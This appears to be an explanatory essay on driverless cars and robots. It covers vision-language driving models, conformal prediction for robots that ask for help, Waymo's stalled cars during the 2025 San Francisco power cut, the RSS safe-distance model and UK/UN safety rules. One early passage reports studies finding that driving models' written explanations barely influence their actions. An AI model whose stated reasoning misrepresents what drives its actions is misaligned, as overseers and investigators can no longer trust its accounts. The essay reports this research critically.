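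Driving models can also rely on what usually happens instead of what the camera shows. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open vision-language models and found that they made confident driving decisions even with no image. Such guesses will often be right in ordinary traffic but are most likely to be wrong in rare scenes, as Uber's software was when it relied on where pedestrians usually cross. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, gave five models degraded images and found that the effects on accuracy and confidence varied between models and datasets. A method meant to restore reliability helped only some of them.

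A written explanation would be valuable to a passenger or an investigator if it described why the car acted. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the text before four models planned their paths. An edit might replace "stop to yield to the pedestrian" with a statement that the way ahead was clear. Changing the meaning of the text moved the path only a little compared with blanking out the cameras. This is partly reassuring, because a car should not hit a visible pedestrian because a sentence is wrong, but it also makes the text weak evidence of why the car acted. Training may strengthen the link between text and action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewarded a model for keeping its observations, reasoning and actions consistent,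 and reports that this also made it more robust in unfamiliar scenes.

Generating an explanation also takes time. If a model produces a 50-token explanation at 100 tokens a second (both figures are illustrative), a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres before planning begins. The planner of Sun and colleagues takes 69 milliseconds, in which the car would travel about 1 metre, but it ran on a data-centre processor that few cars could carry. Wagner and colleagues found that removing the reasoning improved some plans and worsened others, so a developer might let the car act first and explain later, although the explanation would then contribute nothing to the decision.

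Training on varied images seems to help a model detect unusual things, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that language helps. GGDriver beat every vision-language-action model in its comparison on Waymo's test, but its vision network, DINOv2, had learned from a large general collection of images before anyone trained it to drive. LARAD starts from the same network. Whether language adds much to the driving itself remains open, because the scores on Waymo's test are so close.

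### Scenes that never reach the tests

The "unknown" objects in a benchmark are things that somebody recognised and labelled. They are unknown only in that they are not on a list such as the 19 Cityscapes classes. If a model was trained on millions of general photographs, those photographs probably included many of the same kinds of object, such as sofas. High scores on these objects are therefore weak evidence of how the model would handle objects that were absent from its training data and that the benchmark's designers did not anticipate.

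The selection process filters out difficult cases too. Waymo's search relied mainly on labels from its own software, so objects that the software missed were less likely to enter the dataset. *nuReasoning* (2026) used Gemini to pick rare scenes, so scenes that Gemini misunderstood were also less likely to be included. DashBench kept only clips in which the hazard was unambiguous from the 16 frames, which makes the scoring fair but removes scenes that careful people would interpret differently.

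Recognising an object is not enough to decide how to respond to it, as the traffic lights on the back of a truck showed. *nuReasoning* therefore counts a rare object only if it changes how the car should drive. The cone that LARAD treats as a hazard in the lane is a harder problem, because even a perfect anomaly map would look the same whether the cone had fallen off a truck or was part of a row closing the lane. The car should steer round a fallen cone, but steering round one that closes the lane would take it in among the workers.

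A model might reasonably be uncertain which kind of cone it has detected. Waymo's test doesn't let it output a question, because every entry must consist of 20 positions for the car over the next five seconds.

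## Machines that ask a person when unsure

The instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous to a household robot if there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A wrong guess could ruin the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method that helps a robot decide when to act and when to ask.

KnowNo uses a large language model to plan the robot's next step. The model writes four candidate steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The software then presents all five to the model as a multiple-choice question and records the probability of each answer. The fifth option lets the model choose none of the four candidates, which a closed-set classifier cannot do.

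KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that checks a language model's confidence against examples with known answers, to set its cutoff for deciding when to ask a person. The simplest policy would be to ask whenever the top probability falls below a fixed level, say 80%, but language models often give high probabilities to wrong answers, so nobody knows in advance how often an answer with 80% confidence is right.

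### Setting the cutoff

The developer collects n calibration examples, which are situations with a recorded correct option. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, so a high score means the model gave the right answer little weight. The developer also chooses a tolerated error rate, ε. After sorting the scores from smallest to largest, the developer takes the one in this position as the cutoff (the brackets mean rounding up):

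position = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 minus the cutoff. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person.

With 19 examples and a tolerated error rate of 0.1, the threshold is the 18th-smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.3. Suppose the model gives 0.45 to the plastic bowl, 0.40 to the metal one and 0.15 to the other three options together. Both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

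The method works because the score of a new situation from the same source as the calibration examples is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. In 18 of the 20 positions, its score does not exceed the cutoff, so the correct option is among those the robot keeps. The robot therefore has at least a 90% chance of keeping the correct option, however unreliable the model's confidence is. A worse model produces higher scores, which lower the confidence an option needs, so the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

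That 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. By chance, about one in 12 sets of 19 examples would give a true rate below 80%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter cutoff, so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the target.

The robot can still make a confident mistake. If the model gave 0.65 to the metal bowl and 0.25 to the plastic one, only the metal bowl would remain as an option, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking. The method limits how often such errors happen but doesn't account for how bad they are, so starting a fire counts the same as putting a spoon in the wrong drawer.

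Tasks with several steps need a different score. If a robot had a 90% chance of being right at each of five independent steps, it would get the whole task right only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores each calibration task by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were ambiguous about the object, the number ("a few blocks") or the position. They ran 200 trials for each kind of ambiguity with a target success rate of 85%, and KnowNo came closest to that target overall among the methods compared.

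The researchers then tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the model was given only some of these preferences. The other worked in an office kitchen, where it received the bowl instruction. It also had to work out what "it" meant when someone mentioned an apple and a bottle of water and said "it is rotten". The table compares KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a threshold, and with a robot that never asked for help.

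| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The researchers tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning accuracy, so the last column gives the fair comparison. KnowNo asked for help less often than Simple Set, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the toy-food trials. In the kitchen, the model's first choice was right in 62% of tasks, so only about 38% needed help, but the robot asked in 67%. Many of its questions were therefore unnecessary, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous tasks.

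The kitchen robot also completed only 76% of its tasks, short of the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution, so if the robot picks the right bowl but drops it, the task fails without violating the guarantee.

### Asking fewer and better questions

A good assistant asks which mug you want but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can make this distinction, using 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, with one clear and one ambiguous task in each pair. Under its scheme, a robot should always ask about personal preferences but seldom about common sense, though an obvious question is more acceptable if it concerns safety. KnowNo and two other conformal methods performed poorly on the four language models tested, and the researchers concluded that a model's raw probabilities are probably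 a poor measure of its uncertainty. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are now old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained the planning model to leave fewer options above the cutoff by adding a penalty when the correct option and a rival both pass. If the person meant the plastic bowl, the penalty in the example would depend on how far the metal bowl's score exceeds the cutoff, 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. The penalty nearly disappears if the correct option falls well short of the cutoff, so the model learns to favor the correct option before it learns to rule out others. Models trained this way needed less help than models trained in other ways. This is useful for bowls, where one answer is always safer. With mugs, a model might learn to guess the most popular choice and stop asking people who wanted the other one.

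*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also found that using a model's raw probabilities makes robots ask too often. It reduced the questions by restructuring the model's reasoning to make uncertainty explicit before calibration.

Another approach is to assign a penalty to each question. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task, such as gripping an object, and must diagnose the cause. The correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one 10 and a question 3. A robot that is 60% sure of its diagnosis would incur an average penalty of 4.6 by acting at once. With a perfect helper, asking would reduce the penalty to 4, so the robot should ask. But the paper models a helper who is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot falls back on its own diagnosis after an uninformative answer, asking carries an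 average penalty of about 5, so it should act. The imperfect helper lowers the confidence below which the robot should ask from 67% to 55%.

The value of a question also depends on who answers it and when. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an exploring robot that learns to predict how well it would do alone and how well with a remote operator's help, taking the operator's expertise into account. According to the paper, badly timed interventions add to the operator's workload without improving the robot's performance. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for asking by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed, which should count failures such as dropped bowls that KnowNo's guarantee leaves out.

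### Unfamiliar kitchens and wrong answers

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that new situations resemble those in the calibration set, which may not be true in an open-world setting. Suppose every metal bowl in that set was shiny, and the robot moves to a home with a white enamelled steel bowl. The model may assign a 90% probability to this being the plastic bowl, in which case the robot heats it without asking.

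*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) measured this problem on seven engineering datasets. When the new data resembled the calibration data, the ranges produced by conformal methods contained the true value about 95% of the time, as intended. That rate fell under a mild shift in the data and collapsed under a severe one. The datasets did not involve robots, but KnowNo also relies on the assumption that new data will resemble the calibration data.

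Some methods keep adjusting the cutoff as errors come in. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested one on business data disrupted by COVID-19. The method restored the intended coverage, but its sets of possible answers became much less informative. A robot with this problem would ask a person about nearly everything. It would also need to find out the correct answer after acting, which is difficult if nobody tells it that it chose the wrong mug.

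The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. If a robot asks in 67 of 100 tasks and 5% of the answers are wrong, about three more tasks fail. People are usually right about which bowl they meant, because they know their own intentions. But a remote agent has to interpret a street scene, just as the car does, and can get it wrong, as the agent in Austin did by answering "No" to a question about a school bus.

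### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars had a clear rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Three days later, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

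A Waymo car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it can proceed. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of "an abundance of caution". In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) explained that the cars wait until an agent responds. Agents usually respond promptly.

The company did not say what makes a car uncertain at a dark signal. One possible reason is that a lit signal can look dark, for instance when glare hides a red light. Some caution makes sense, because a car that mistook a red light for a dark one would stop and then drive into cross traffic that had a green light.

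The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights lose power |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power |
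| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation clearly exceed their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives the most reports of incidents |

### How a small excess becomes a long queue

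On an ordinary day, Waymo's cars request human help at different times and places for largely unrelated reasons, so the total number of requests stays fairly steady. A power cut can cause hundreds of cars to request help at once.

Suppose the available agents can answer 20 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 22, only 10% above capacity, the queue grows by two every minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach an agent. A stalled car also blocks others, which may then lengthen the queue with requests of their own.

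These numbers are illustrative, because Waymo has not published how many requests it received, how long each took or how many agents were available. The backlog is slightly puzzling given the figures it did publish. If all 7,000 crossings happened in the six hours before Waymo suspended service, they averaged about 20 a minute. Ten agents could have kept up with that average even if every crossing had required a 30-second check. So the requests must have bunched together, taken longer or reached too few agents, or many must have come from cars stuck in traffic for other reasons.

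Suspending the service at 5:55 pm did not clear the streets at once. People still had to answer requests from stalled cars, and cars on their way to a depot or parking place had to cross more dark junctions. This may be why the city's reports peaked after the suspension.

### What the stalled cars blocked

From noon to 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Some reports mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, made the same mistake in its summary of a city hearing.

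In more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving on its own. Waymo cautioned that the total overstates how many stops dark signals caused, because it includes ordinary traffic jams and congested merges. The company initially claimed the figure was confidential. The length of the stops matters more to an ambulance crew than their number, but Waymo still has not disclosed how long they lasted.

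The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. The city's count is probably too low, because its staff put running the service ahead of filling in reports. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves, while the city had documented at least four.

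A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Meanwhile, 911 calls were about 40% above average. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls without getting an effective response.

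According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who deals with each car separately may tell one to proceed while the car in front is still waiting for an answer. To clear such a jam, someone must decide which car moves first.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now marks areas that have a power cut and tells its cars. Like a map of traffic lights, this changes how much evidence the software needs. If one signal in 1,000 is normally dark, a camera image might make it only 50% likely that a signal is out. If 90% of the signals in the area are out, the same image makes it more than 99.9% likely, so the car has little reason to ask a person. Marking one area can therefore avoid hundreds of questions. An area may stay marked after the power returns, so the cars still have to check carefully for a red light.

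Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. On 20 December, about an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, and an alert might have shortened that delay. According to KQED, the company improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representatives would not give numbers.

KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026, or one for every 43. By November the fleet had reached 4,488, according to Rivers. A larger fleet doesn't necessarily need proportionally more operators if each car needs help less often, but a company that staffs for the average number of requests will still fall behind when many cars need help at once. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During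 Crises* (2025), argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

The city asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address in its current rulemaking. That is hard to accept, given the three cases in which Waymo's cars got in the way of fire crews or an ambulance. A California law passed in 2024 already addressed part of the problem by requiring companies, from July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The requirement should shorten the wait on the hotline, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an answer.

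### When it is safe to wait

KnowNo and Waymo's confirmation checks use the same basic idea, but under very different conditions.

| | Robot with two bowls | Waymo car at a dark signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking | A few seconds of the user's attention | An agent's time, and a blocked lane while the car waits |
| Time available | Usually minutes | Often seconds before traffic builds up |
| Simultaneous requests | One | Potentially hundreds, to a shared pool of agents |
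| Is waiting safe? | Yes, the bowls stay where they are | Only briefly, and not everywhere |

KnowNo's cutoff does not depend on how long an answer will take. That is reasonable in a kitchen, but in traffic the delay matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a signal the car has classified as dark is really red, that crossing on red has a loss of 100, and that each minute spent blocking the junction has a loss of 1. Crossing without asking then has an expected loss of 2. If the person it asks is always right, the car should ask only if it expects an answer within two minutes.

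Driverless cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure, Koopman told Fortune (2025). He saw the San Francisco stoppages as an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He seems largely right, since Waymo could have withdrawn its cars sooner. But the software also contributed, because it kept cars waiting at junctions for answers that were slow to come. Dozens of cars stopping together can block a street, a danger that testing one car at a time would not reveal.

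Waiting can also run a car's battery down. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

A safer fallback is to take the cars off the road before trouble starts. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its whole San Francisco service at 4 am on 23 November 2026 because storms were coming. Its cars had caused traffic backups during flooding the week before. This works for storms, which forecasters can predict, but an earthquake gives almost no warning and may also cut the cars off from their remote agents. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic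 lights. A car without a connection has to clear the junction on its own.

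## Writing road rules precisely enough for a machine

A self-driving car that has lost its connection cannot get outside help, so it depends on the rules already in its software. Traffic law states many of those rules vaguely, but the car's planning software needs a figure for a term like "safe distance", or a way to calculate one, before the car sets off. Engineers have tried to define such terms mathematically. Lawmakers in Britain and at the United Nations have mostly kept the broad terms and left companies to explain how their cars meet them.

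### A formula for "safe distance"

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. RSS is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when your actions could harm others. It is based on five common-sense rules: a driver should not hit anyone from behind, should not cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something that others give, should take care where visibility is poor, and should avoid an accident whenever that is possible without causing another.

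RSS uses a worst case to calculate how far a car must stay behind another to avoid hitting it. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may speed up during that moment, and then brakes, perhaps less hard than the car in front. The original distance was safe if the cars do not touch.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r and v_f | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each (about 45 mph) |
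| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | Least braking of the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Greatest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

During the response time, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v_r + ρa. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The rear car therefore needs another (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min), while the front car stops in v_f²/(2b_max). The gap between them has to make up the difference:

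d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing the places where the cars stop is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the cars reach the same speed, the rear car is faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

In the example, the rear car travels 10.4 metres while responding, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. That is close to the two-second gap that Britain's Highway Code recommends, which is 40 metres at the initial speed of 20 m/s.

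When the gap falls below the minimum, the car may take its full response time before braking, but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided that the car in front never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. With several cars nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. This works because the rules only cap acceleration. The designers avoided a norm conflict by leaving out any rule that a car must speed up when another approaches fast from behind. With such a rule, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

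### What the formula assumes

The formula gives a precise minimum distance only after somebody has chosen its inputs. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The last column gives the number of cars one lane could carry per hour if each were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Assumption | Minimum distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 43 m | 1,500 |
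| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 24 m | 2,500 |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 63 m | 1,100 |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 48 m | 1,400 |
| Front car stops instantly | 68 m | 1,000 |

The formula replaces the question of how far is safe with the questions of how hard the car in front might brake and how hard the car behind can. This is progress, because engineers can measure braking. But cars, tyres and road surfaces vary, and somebody still has to decide how unusual a case the formula should cover. A good sports car on a dry road can brake at about 10 m/s², so a regulator who sets b_max, the hardest braking assumed for the car in front, at 8 m/s² accepts a small risk behind sports cars. The regulator has to judge whether that risk is acceptable, because no measurement can show it.

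The guarantee can also fail if an assumption is wrong. Suppose a car follows at 24 metres because its software assumes it can brake at 6 m/s², but its worn tyres allow only 4 m/s². In the worst case, it hits the car in front at about 28 mph even though it kept the distance its rule required.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that a very high b_max makes the model safer but the driving extremely defensive. At the limit, the car has to treat everything ahead as stationary. They argued that regulators should set the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads. The car would then have to recognise ice, so applying the rule would again depend on uncertain perception.

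The model also needed exceptions from the start. If two cars are driving slowly up a hill and the front one rolls back into the other, most people would blame the front car, so the model can't hold the rear car responsible for every collision with the car in front. The researchers therefore added a separate definition for cars moving towards each other, under which they expect the car going the wrong way to brake harder. They found this exception by imagining a case, much as Hart tested his definition of "vehicle" on a toy car.

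*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the RSS rule on cutting in permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. Squeezing into a gap may seem normal in central Rome but reckless in a Swiss village.

### Ranking rules that conflict

RSS defines individual rules, but a car also needs a way to choose which rule to break when it cannot keep them all. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a method they used on the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority. Under each rule, every possible outcome has a score for how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance.

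The same traffic rule can be turned into a precise score in several ways, and the choice matters because the score guides the car when a violation is unavoidable. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h. One plan exceeds it for four seconds and peaks at 50 km/h, while another exceeds it for two seconds and peaks at 65 km/h. If the score only records whether the car broke the limit, the plans are tied. If it counts the seconds over the limit, and lower is better, the second plan wins with 2 against 4. Multiplying those seconds by the greatest excess speed reverses the result, with 20 for the first plan and 40 for the second.

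In the paper's simplest conflict, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle and can only get round it by crossing a double solid line. The rule against collisions ranks higher than the rule about the line, so the car crosses if nothing is coming the other way. In less urgent cases, the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line, provided the road is clear, if it is necessary to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road-maintenance vehicle doing 10 mph or less. The 10 mph threshold is exact, but "necessary" and "clear" remain matters of judgement.

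Another example from Censi and colleagues applies to the case of the moving van on the narrow street. The car has four possible paths, and the table shows which rules each one breaks.

| Path | Gets stuck | Crosses the line | Passes too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up to the van and stop | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Cross the line | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the line and swing wide | No | Yes | No |

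If getting stuck is ranked as the worst violation and path length as the least important, stopping is the worst option and crossing the line is better than swinging wide. The rulebook must still rank clearance against the line to determine whether the car crosses to leave more room or squeezes past to stay in its lane. If two people were carrying a sofa beside the van, most drivers would surely give them room. The rulebook also needs a number for "too close", which Censi and colleagues suggest learning from local driving data while the safety rules stay fixed at the top of the ranking.

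A strict ranking has an advantage over adding up penalties. If Waymo's software had ranked staying stopped for a school bus above getting out of its way, no change in its predictions could have reversed that choice. The drawback is that the smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. In one version of the obstacle example, crossing the line would mean hitting an oncoming car. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Applied strictly, the same ranking would make the car choose a fatal crash that was somebody else's fault over a scraped door that was its own fault.

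Rulebooks also rank complete outcomes, including what everyone else on the road does, but a car has to choose before it knows the outcome. If the top rule scored the probability of a collision instead, the car might take an hour's detour to reduce that probability by one in a billion. To prevent this, an engineer would also have to judge how small a difference in risk must be for the car to ignore it.

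A company can start with the same base rulebook in every country and add local rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. Censi and colleagues proved that ranking two rules whose order had been left open, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a preference the rulebook already had. Adding a rule higher up can reverse one. The duty to stop for a school bus has to rank high, so a company that adds it when entering a new state may have to recheck decisions that don't involve buses.

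### The careful and competent driver

Britain's test is much broader. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Safely" means "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The Act gives no number for either, but it requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, written so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and will make the roads safer overall.

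The phrase is already the legal benchmark for human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Falling below it is careless driving, and falling far below it can be dangerous driving. Courts have therefore applied it to many kinds of mistakes, though people made those mistakes and the courts judged them after the event.

The government published a draft of the principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026). There are ten. A self-driving vehicle should:

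1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with other road users, especially the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within its design limits
10. suit the territory where it operates

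Several of the draft's principles apply to problems Waymo had in 2025 and 2026. The first mentions temporary restrictions such as roadworks, the fourth would apply to a flooded road, and the eighth includes responding to instructions from officials. But the draft does not rank the principles, so it is unclear which takes priority when obeying a road marking conflicts with avoiding a hazard.

The careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had offered two alternatives, which were to match a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault or to be safer than the average human driver. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a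 higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

Nobody has clearly defined the standard. People at public workshops moderately supported it but often found it somewhat ambiguous, and they described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than accident rates. The government took the same approach and decided against a numerical target, partly because British trials are too small to provide the data and partly because accident figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road.

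British officials have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess a vehicle's behaviour much as they would a learner's. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific standard for automated lane-keeping, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. In a driving test, an examiner can reasonably assume that a person who copes with 40 minutes of ordinary traffic also knows not to drive between the cones into a closed lane, but Waymo's cars have shown that this assumption fails for software.

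### The timetable in Britain and at the United Nations

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The industry body ITS UK called the draft a strong foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in a ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, that the final principles would go before it in 2027. The Department for Transport plans to bring the full Act into effect from the second half of 2027.

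Until then, companies can apply for permits to carry passengers without a driver under a scheme that began on 15 May 2026. London's first service did not use the scheme. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September with a licensed driver in every car, and that by the next day no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The rides still had drivers on 1 November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

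The United Nations regulation is further along. In June 2026, its forum on vehicle rules approved identical requirements under two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer with approval in one country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such recognition. The United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation under the 1958 agreement on 28 July and gave countries six months to object. Unless enough countries object, the regulation should take effect in early 2027.

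The regulation requires a driving system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", almost the same words as the British Act. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the negotiations, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once it is in use. The regulation prescribes no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

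Negotiators are still writing a guidance document to explain the broad terms. They planned to discuss it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that Britain proposed new wording to clarify one of these terms, "unreasonable disruption" to traffic. Under that wording, a car may join a motorway, slow down for a traffic light or wait to turn, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had met the same difficulty. If being careful meant never affecting anyone else, a car could change lanes only into an enormous gap and would block traffic while waiting for one.

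### Customs that no rulebook lists

Drivers also follow customs that depart from the law and vary from place to place. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver waiting to turn left goes as soon as the light turns green, ahead of oncoming cars that have right of way. In Britain, a driver who flashes the headlights usually means "go ahead", although the Highway Code advises flashing them only to let others know you are there. In some other countries, it tends to mean "I'm not stopping". A self-driving car that learned the signal in one country could misread it in another.

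A car should expect such customs even if it does not follow them. A robotaxi in Boston need not make a Massachusetts left, but it should be ready for an oncoming driver to make one when its own light turns green. Uber's software went wrong in Tempe partly because it predicted a pedestrian's movements using something like the law on crossing the road. Sometimes a car may have to follow a custom as well. At a crowded junction where drivers make room only for those who edge forward, it may otherwise wait a long time for a clear gap.

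The tenth British principle partly addresses this problem by requiring comparisons with human drivers to come from similar places and to represent British drivers who are sober and attentive and who obey the traffic rules. This filter is sensible for judging how a vehicle should drive, but it would be a bad one for the data used to train a vehicle to predict other drivers, because it would remove those whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

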